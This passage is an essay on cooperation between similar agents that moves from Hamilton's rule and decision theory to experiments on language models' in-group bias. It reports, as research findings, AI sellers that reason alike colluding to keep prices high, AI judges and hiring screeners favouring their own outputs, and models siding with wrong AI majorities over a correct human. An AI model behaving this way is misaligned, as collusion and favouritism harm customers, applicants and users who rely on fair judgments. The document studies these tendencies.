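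*Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) applies Hamilton's rule to teams of robots that explore dangerous places. Each robot has a value, and its relatedness to a teammate is the teammate's value divided by its own. If one robot has a value of 1 and another a value of 4, the first has a relatedness of 4 to the second, and the second has a relatedness of 0.25 to the first. The less valuable robot should therefore accept a loss of 1 whenever its teammate gains more than 0.25, while the more valuable robot should do so only if its teammate gains more than 4. Relatedness between full siblings, by contrast, is the same in both directions and never above 1.

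The ratio gives all the robots the same goal. The cheap robot's total is its own payoff plus four times the expensive robot's. The expensive robot's total is its own payoff plus a quarter of the cheap robot's, which is the same sum divided by 4. Any robot that changes its route to improve its own total therefore also improves the team's total, in which each member's payoff is weighted by its value. Butler and colleagues proved that the team reaches the best joint plan under certain conditions on the shape of that total. Otherwise, it can settle on a plan that no robot can improve alone, even though a better one exists. In simulations, altruistic robots duplicated less of one another's exploration and shifted risk towards the cheaper robots, while covering about as much of the map. The researchers also ran the method on small wheeled robots.

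Nothing here corresponds to a population average. Designers choose weights that are zero or positive, and adding ten more robots leaves the existing weights unchanged, so no robot ever accepts a loss to harm a teammate for being less similar to it than the others are. Displacement still matters, because a robot adds up its effects on every teammate. If two teammates have equal weights, moving a charging slot from one to the other gains nothing. If the hazards destroy a cheap robot, the designers can install its altruistic programme in the replacement.

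### Choices as evidence

Two agents with no goals in common may still have a reason to cooperate if they tend to make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. A player who cooperates loses c, and the partner gains b. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting.

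The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out another way of calculating in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). An agent asks how well it should expect to do given that it makes each choice, and counts the choice as evidence about everything connected with it. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Write P(C given C) for the chance that the partner cooperates given that the agent does, and P(C given D) for the chance that the partner cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of P(C given C) × b − c, and defecting has P(C given D) × b, so the agent cooperates when

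[P(C given C) − P(C given D)] × b > c

The difference in brackets has the same form as the conditional version of relatedness, with cooperating in place of carrying the allele. With b = 3 and c = 1, it has to exceed one-third for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

Cooperation can be worthwhile between partners who resemble each other only slightly, if the benefit to the partner is large enough relative to one's own loss. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) described two prisoners who may each take a thousand dollars or decline it. If one declines, the other receives a million. In Newcomb's problem, a single chooser may take a visible thousand, and he also receives a million if a predictor expected him to leave it. Lewis argued that these are the same problem, because a good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of him in the same position,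 and a fellow prisoner is a replica, if perhaps a poor one. On Jeffrey's calculation, it is worth declining the thousand if the replica's choice matches one's own more than 50.05 per cent of the time, averaged over the two choices. For b = 3 and c = 1 the figure is two-thirds, which is equivalent to the threshold of one-third.

Identical, deterministic copies that receive identical inputs always make the same choice. If one cooperates, the probability that another cooperates is 1, and if it defects, the probability is 0. The difference is 1, so they pass the test even in a world that contains only copies of them. Dawkins's lizards would have no relatedness in such a world, because relatedness requires actual competitors without the trait. For an agent deciding what to do, it is enough that it could choose differently and that its copies would then do the same. Absolute similarity therefore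 matters for this kind of cooperation.

The similarity has to be in how the agents' choices come about, because frequent agreement isn't enough. If two agents each cooperate 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they will make the same choice 90.5 per cent of the time. But neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's. Each is as likely to cooperate when the other cooperates as when the other defects, so the difference between those two probabilities is zero.

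### The causal objection

Lewis would have defected, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". He accepted that people who decline the thousand will probably receive the million. But a prisoner's choice has no causal effect on his partner's, so whether or not he gets the million, he ends up with a thousand more by taking the thousand than by declining it. This is the position of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes.

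Evidential theorists reply that a copy can never get the payoff of 3 that makes defection tempting. Two copies get 2 each if they cooperate and nothing if they defect, so an agent that knows this should cooperate. The causal theorist agrees that these are the only possible outcomes but holds that defecting adds 1 to an agent's payoff whatever the other copy does. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld have argued that it makes little sense to treat AI agents' decisions as independent when the agents may use the same module to make them. But running the module on one computer has no effect on another computer, so the causal theorist can still favor defection.

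The disagreement disappears for someone who writes the instructions for both copies, because that person's decision causes both choices. Instructing the copies to cooperate gives each of them 2 instead of 0. A causal theorist who designs agents can therefore make them cooperate with their copies, while believing that each agent would do better to defect if it were free to choose.

### What selection makes of the same formula

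Calculating fitness in evolution doesn't require deciding which theory is right. In *Darwin Meets "The Logic of Decision"* (1994), the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that Jeffrey's calculation gives the right expected fitness whenever individuals do not meet at random. His *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002) derived Hamilton's rule from it. Here the probabilities are the actual proportions of partners that each type meets. If cooperators mostly meet cooperators, they receive more help, whether or not any individual's choice causes its partner's.

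The bracket can have very different values depending on whether it is calculated from an agent's beliefs about its own choice or from the proportions in a population. Suppose 80 per cent of a population are copies of one evidential reasoner and the rest always defect. Agents meet at random and cannot tell the two types apart. A reasoner expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.8 if it cooperates itself and 0 if it defects, so the difference is 0.8 and it cooperates. Reasoners then get an average payoff of 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, and defectors get 2.4. Relatedness in the population is zero, because both types have the same 80 per cent chance of a cooperative partner. If payoffs determine how many copies each type leaves, the defectors spread until reasoners fall to a third of the population, at which point the reasoners also stop cooperating.

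Some theorists interpret Hamilton's rule causally. Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, compares two methods of calculating fitness that give the same total. The direct-fitness method credits an individual with the help it receives from its neighbours, while the inclusive-fitness method credits it with the effects its own behaviour has on others, weighted by relatedness. Martens argues that only the inclusive-fitness method separates the causes clearly, and that it has the structure of causal decision theory. On this interpretation, relatedness again represents shared goals, because it is the weight an individual puts on others' payoffs. A causal decision theorist who cares about a partner's payoff 0.4 times as much as her own will cooperate when 0.4 × b exceeds c, without considering whether the partner's choice matches hers.

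Caring about a partner and choosing alike lead to the same behaviour only if costs and benefits are additive. Hamilton suggested in 1971 that we could resolve games by adding r times the partner's payoff to one's own in every outcome. Skyrms tried this with clones, for which r is 1, in a game where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. The sums are 6 for two cooperators, 4 for two defectors and 8 for a mixed pair. Agents that cared about their clones as much as themselves would therefore want exactly one of the two to defect. But clones that always do the same thing can never form a mixed pair, so they should cooperate and get 3 each.

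### The index of assortativity

Cooperators can survive among defectors if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2001; journal version 2003), the economist Theodore Bergstrom measured this tendency with the index of assortativity, which applies to families, neighbours and chosen partners. The index is the expected share of cooperators among those a cooperator meets, minus the expected share among those a defector meets. For full siblings who each copy one parent at random, it is one-half, the same as their relatedness, whether they inherit the behaviour or learn it.

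Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, also describes how individuals behave once selection has reached equilibrium. If the index is a constant a, they act as though their partner would copy their choice with probability a and otherwise behave like a random member of the population. He calls this the semi-Kantian rule, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only as one could want everyone to act. Animals that have never reasoned about evidence could come to behave like evidential reasoners because selection favored those that happened to meet their own kind.

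The index can change with the share of cooperators in the population. Bergstrom considered players who carry an imperfect label of their type and who all prefer partners labelled as cooperators, so that everyone ends up with a partner who has the same label. Suppose the labels are right 90 per cent of the time. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 82 per cent of the time and a defector meets one 18 per cent of the time, so the index is the difference, 0.64. When 99 per cent cooperate, even most players labelled as defectors are cooperators, so nearly everyone meets a cooperator and the index falls to about 0.07, although the labels are as accurate as before. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators would grow from about 8 per cent of the population to about 92 per cent and then stop. An AI agent's model name could work as a label of this kind, and how much it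 protected cooperators would depend on how many defectors were left in the market.

### Cooperating on a similarity score

Earlier game theorists had shown that programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code, for instance by cooperating only with an exact copy. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) asked how much less information would be enough. In their model, two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf, and the policies receive only a number measuring how differently they make the present decision. One simple policy cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold and defects otherwise.

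In their example, b is 3 and c is 1, and each policy receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.8, its policy cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which saves the player 0.4 on average. But the thresholds are now 0.2 apart, so the other policy cooperates only 80 per cent of the time, and the first player loses 0.6 on average. The partner's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's own, and one-half is greater than c/b, which is one-third, so neither player gains by lowering its threshold and mutual cooperation is stable.

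The players in this model are like the person who writes the instructions. Choosing a policy changes the difference score and therefore the other policy's behaviour, so a causal theorist can accept the result. Mutual defection is also stable. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome in which each does at least as well as it could guarantee for itself, including very lopsided ones. More natural measures narrow the range of stable outcomes. If the measure treats both players alike, no policy counts as closer to a given policy than its own copy, and a further condition on large differences holds, then in games like this one the best stable outcome gives both players the same payoff.

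The team then trained neural networks on a harder version, in which cooperating meant approximating a complicated mathematical function. Each player received −1 under full cooperation and −5 under mutual defection. The networks were trained in turn against each other, and all 26 runs that began from random networks ended close to mutual defection. A policy that cooperates with similar policies does well only against another of its kind, and the networks had little chance of finding such a policy by accident. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they were trained against each other. Partial cooperation remained in 26 of the 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

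### Similarity scores and language models

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar they were to the other player, and took ten answers at each score. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of its answers, and not at all at the highest scores.

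The models' written reasoning resembles the philosophers' dispute. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker over whom it had no control, as Lewis would. Others took the score to be the chance that the other player would make the same choice as they did, but they differed over what it would do the rest of the time. This affects how high the score must be to justify cooperation. Because the benefit in this game is twice the cost, the other player's probability of cooperating must be more than one-half higher if the model cooperates than if it defects. If a partner that does not match always defects, a score above 50 per cent is enough. If it does the opposite of what the model does, the score must be above 75 per cent. Nearly all the models justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves, and their reasoning showed little concern for the other player's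 welfare.

Kundu and colleagues formalised the idea with an equilibrium in which each player assumes that if it changes its strategy, the others will follow with a given probability. When that probability is 0, this is the standard equilibrium of game theory, in which everyone defects. When it is 1, the equilibrium is the best outcome that identical players can reach by acting alike. The model contains no population average, and Kundu and colleagues offer it as a description of how language models behave, not as a theory of how a rational agent ought to behave.

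A score justifies cooperation only if it helps predict the other player's choice in this game. To test whether the models took this into account, the researchers varied the stated source of the score. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, difficult exam questions and sequences of random coin tosses. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised the random sequences as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. In the original experiment, three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

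The team also calculated real similarity scores for pairs drawn from five of the models. Agreement was high almost everywhere except on the exam questions, where the models' answers differed so much that they nearly always defected against each other. Scores based on moral questions and personality tests led to mostly cooperative play, which gained about 72 per cent of what full cooperation would have added. But one of the five, GPT 5.4 mini, defected whatever the score. It still scored as highly similar to models that cooperate at high scores, so a model that cooperates with it because they agree on moral questions will be worse off.

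Letting the models judge similarity did not remove this problem. When they read another model's answers and reasoning, they often rated it as much more similar to themselves than the rate of matching answers suggested, and the ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged. Play based on these ratings captured 40 to 80 per cent of the possible gain, depending on the test and on what the judge could read.

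Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might also collude against their users or third parties. Two AI sellers that reason alike could both keep their prices high, benefiting each other at their customers' expense. A seller that cared about its customers would also count their loss, but the calculation for correlated choices includes only the choosing agent's own payoffs.

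## How language models treat their own group in experiments

The models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because they were given a number for how similar the other player was. Agents at work rarely receive such a number and have to judge similarity from a piece of text, a name or a label. Researchers have tested whether language models favour whatever resembles them. Some of these experiments can distinguish whether a model favours others because they really are like it or because the situation contrasts them with somebody else.

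### Human prose and model prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five language models write product advertisements, abstracts of scientific papers and film summaries. The same models then acted as buyers and readers, choosing between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. They saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants faced similar choices without knowing who had written what, but only for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

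| Writer | Item | People choosing the model's text | Models choosing the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

A model may write better advertisements than a person, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only how much more often models chose the model-written text than human judges did. For GPT-4's texts, the difference was 53 percentage points for products but only 12 for films. The human baseline is weak because only six people judged each kind of item.

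The same five models were both writers and buyers, so the data can also be used to test whether each model favours its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results for every combination of writer and buyer. On products, models chose their own description over the human one 78.8 per cent of the time, and another model's description over the human one 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the excess for a model's own text was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an excess of five points, but could have missed one of three or less. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI engines describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to its business.

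Every choice was between human text and a model's text, so no model had to choose between its own prose and another model's. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Among the later work that Żatuchin reviews, Wu and colleagues inferred which web content Gemini, GPT and Claude each prefer, and found that the engines shared 79 to 84 per cent of these preferences. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges of equally good answers, and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

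Other results suggest that models favour their own output or that of related models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring in which applicants write their résumés with a language model and employers screen them with one. According to *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, an article from the US research institute TRAILS, the screening models may favour résumés that the same model wrote over those written by people or rival systems. Żatuchin also cites work by Awuni and colleagues, who found that judges scored models of their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though no judge scored its own output.

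In *Reply to Yu et al*, the original team (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) accept that the models may be reacting to a typical "AI style" that improves their view of the product, rather than recognising their own kind. They point out that this would harm human sellers just as much.

Goel and colleagues measured how similar each judge was to each writer, which most of these studies do not do. Nine models marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The team calculated similarity from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble each other, but the link held for every judge after the team allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model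 to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent.

This need not be favouritism. A judge without an answer key accepts answers it believes, so it will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Two people who learned the same false date at school would mark each other's answers correct without any loyalty between them. Żatuchin raises the same problem with a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models relied more on background passages they had written themselves. Those passages repeat what the model already thinks, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for one's own text from agreement with its content.

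According to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, models changed their judgment of identical texts when told who had written them, and generally trusted humans more than other AIs. Models may therefore favour AI prose when its author is not named, but rate it lower when told that an AI wrote it.

### Outvoted by seven peers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32 per cent of the time. Dominic Abrams and colleagues found in 1990 that conformity rose to 58 per cent when the wrong answer came from the person's own group and fell to 8 per cent when it came from another group.

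In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted this design for 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks ranged from a text version of Asch's lines to science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered the questions alone, and the researchers kept only those it got right. They then asked those questions again, showing the model answers from seven other participants, all scripted to give the same wrong answer. Conformity is the share of trials in which the model switched to that answer.

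A sentence in the model's instructions stated which group it belonged to, and each participant's answer had a group label. The groups were either blue and green, with no further meaning, or AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. In a baseline condition, nobody had a label.

| Division | Majority from own group | Majority from other group | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
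|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels (baseline) | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average of the three divisions | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

On average, models conformed more to a wrong majority labelled as their own group than to an unlabelled one, and less to a majority labelled as the other group. The increase for their own group was much smaller than in people. When the groups were model families, ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own family, but the average increase was not statistically significant. One of the two exceptions was a small Llama model that conformed 40.8 per cent of the time without labels and less under every label. Without that model, the increase for families is significant too.

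The division between AIs and humans produced the narrowest gap, at 5.6 points, compared with 9.5 for model families and 12.2 for meaningless colours. If actual likeness decided whom the models trusted, that gap should have been the widest. The fall for a human majority was not significant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to take human input seriously may keep models from discounting human opinions, and that models may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human. In that case, the baseline is already a human majority, so a human label would change little.

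The GPT label is the most interesting for relative similarity. GPT models are AI assistants, which counted as the model's own group when the contrast was with humans and were more persuasive than the baseline. But GPT models were outsiders when the contrast was with the model's own family, and conformity to them was about half the baseline. The comparison is imperfect because the labels were worded differently and the name GPT may have a reputation of its own. Still, the result is what we would expect if the zero point of similarity depended on which groups were being compared.

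When Soffer and colleagues told the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority halved and most of the group effects disappeared. Only the colour groups kept a small effect in both directions.

Soffer and colleagues then had one of the seven participants give the right answer. In Asch's experiments, a single correct ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from that group made almost no difference to conformity, and a correct ally from the other group raised it from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. When the other group was human, conformity rose from 17.4 to 20 per cent, so the model was slightly more likely to side with the AIs that were wrong when one human gave the right answer. Again, this held only when the models answered without reasoning.

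Stated trustworthiness mattered more than a shared label. In a further test, the labels showed whether participants had a safety credential but did not mention the model's own status. The models conformed to a wrong majority 19.6 per cent of the time when its members had the credential and 6.2 per cent when they lacked it. Telling a model that it also lacked the credential raised its conformity to uncredentialed participants back towards the baseline but never above it.

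### Self-categorization theory

Self-categorization theory, from psychology, makes the same kind of comparison as Hamilton's r. In *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987), John Turner and colleagues proposed that people see themselves as members of different groups at different times. They treat a set of individuals as a group to the extent that its members differ less from one another than from the others present. One measure of this is the average difference between members and outsiders divided by the average difference among members. The category with the higher ratio fits the situation better.

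Suppose that two models of the same family differ by 2 on some scale, models of different families differ by 3, and any model differs from any person by 9. A room holds two models of family A and two of family B. A member of A differs from outsiders by 3 and from its fellow member by 2, so the ratio of these differences for its family is 1.5. If two people join them, its average difference from outsiders rises to 6 and the ratio to 3. But if all four models are treated as one group, a member of A differs from the other models by about 2.7 on average and from the people by 9, so the ratio is about 3.4. Adding the people therefore makes "AI" a better category than "family A", even though the models have not changed.

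Hamilton's r changes in a similar way when humans join the market, but its average is calculated over those who lose places when others gain. The average in the psychological ratio is calculated over whoever the person is comparing, whether or not they compete for anything. According to the theory, habit and expectation also influence which category people use, so they may not use a category even when its ratio is high.

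The colour results fit the theory better than they fit actual likeness. A model knew only the participants' answers, which were identical, and their colours. Judged by colour alone, members of the blue group were identical to each other and different from everyone in the green group. Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed the same tendency in people in 1971, when sorting them into arbitrary categories was enough to make them favour their own group. The theory would also lead us to expect a strong division between AIs and humans, but the models barely discounted human majorities.

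Soffer and colleagues think the models are more likely to have learned the pattern from text than to categorise themselves as people do. Text contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders, so a label in a prompt might just make certain answers more probable.

### Real families and false labels

An experiment can separate the effects of actual likeness and labels only if the two don't always match. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, did this with groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader by a three-quarters majority. In the other, called Exclusion, they repeatedly voted to remove an agent until only a few were left. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others of its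 choice. The agents succeeded or failed together, and none had anything to gain by supporting its own family.

The team recorded how often an agent that received a message then voted the same way as the sender. They used software to find clusters of agents that followed one another, and scored how well the clusters matched the model families. A score of 0 means the match was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. The agents saw no family names in some runs, the true names in others, and in the rest, names shuffled so that every agent had a false one. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes and family proportions.

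| Names the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Choosing a leader | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents in the first row differed as much in architecture and training as those in the second, but they did not form factions. When names were shuffled, agents followed others who shared their false name. The highest scores in the last row come from groups of nine with families of four, three and two. Giving everyone a false name in these groups required giving all the members of one family the same name, so the false groups partly overlapped with the real ones. Using colours instead of family names also produced factions every time, and in some Exclusion groups the factions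 matched the colours almost perfectly.

Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the other agents' messages. Each model assigned slightly higher probability to messages from its true family, however the agents were labeled. But which votes the models were inclined to adopt depended on the labels.

The factions hurt performance. When agents knew one another's families, they took on average 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family membership from the agents. The researchers tested only open-weight models, mostly in games they had designed.

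Their labels were all or nothing, so they could not show whether favour grows with similarity. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, varied similarity by giving GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B personas, short descriptions of a person for the model to play. For each persona, they generated six others, ranging from "completely unrelated" to "almost same". The model answered a question alone and then heard from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one, who each recommended a different wrong answer.

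The models adopted the similar peer's mistake more often than the dissimilar peer's, and the difference grew as the gap in similarity between the two peers widened. The difference almost vanished when Lei and colleagues hid the personas. GPT-4o showed the bias most strongly in the school and university subjects where its own answers were least accurate, and an instruction to judge arguments on their merits reduced the bias.

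Lei and colleagues relate the bias to the gap between the two peers' similarity to the model's persona, which is a relative measure. But a wide gap usually means both a more similar insider and a less similar outsider. Suppose one pair of peers has similarities of 1.0 and 0.4 to the model's persona, and another pair has 0.6 and 0. The gap is 0.6 in both. The bias should be the same for both pairs if it depends only on relative similarity, but it could differ if absolute similarity also matters. We cannot tell which is true from the general trend. The similarity is also between two fictional characters, so it doesn't measure how much a model resembles the system behind the other persona.

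### Favouritism that costs something

None of the experiments described so far required a model to give up anything to favour its own group. Hamilton's rule is about help that leaves the helper worse off, so *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) is more relevant. Chen tested 15 models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic in about 4,400 small societies. A standard society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. Over ten rounds, each agent repeatedly divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of who had given what to whom. Chen then gave the agents single decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves.

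The group label had less effect when agents could keep the points for themselves. Across the 12 models that responded strongly to it, the label alone was worth a median of about 6 points out of 10 to the agent's own group when agents with no shared history gave up nothing by giving. It was worth about 2 when they lost each point they gave. Earlier experiments had used allocations in which agents gave up nothing, which is partly why language models looked so partisan.

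When giving had a cost, the agents' history mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of experience added 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which the agents extended to strangers with the same label. The size of this effect depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but it persisted under every wording in the nine stronger models.

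Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. In the table, favouritism is the points given to a member of the agent's own group minus the points given to a member of the other group. In the last column's history, both groups favour their own members, but this insider has been stingy to the agent and this outsider has been generous.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
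|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All the agents in a society ran the same model, so they were all equally similar to the agent making the decision. Yet an agent's favouritism towards its own group ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on what it had seen that group do. Chen concludes that the agents conform to their group's observed behaviour and use the group label to extend this to strangers. Stronger models also keep track of individuals, and side with a generous outsider over a stingy insider.

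In live games, GPT-6 Astra divided its points equally in 590 of 592 replies. This does not show that it is impartial, because every agent opened with an equal split and so none of them ever saw anything else. When Chen gave it an invented history of partisan groups, it became partisan. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own, so conformity is not equally strong in both directions.

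Chen offered agents a free switch to another group 2,304 times, and on eight of the 15 OpenAI models no agent accepted. But after a switch, whether or not the agent had chosen it, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one.

If Chen is right, favouritism measured in one setting may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in another. The disposition that copying could spread would be the tendency to conform, which nearly every model in the study has to some degree. Most of the models come from one company, and Chen ran only some of the tests on the Claude models.

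Points did not determine which agents Chen copied, so an agent that gave everything away was as likely to appear in the next society as one that kept it all. In the decisions where giving had a cost, the giver lost one point for each point the recipient gained. This made b and c equal, so selection would not favour giving even between clones. Yet agents with a history kept fewer than three of their ten points on all but two of the OpenAI models. If agents with more points had been copied more, as bacteria that grew more were under global competition, a rival that accepted these gifts and gave nothing back would have spread.
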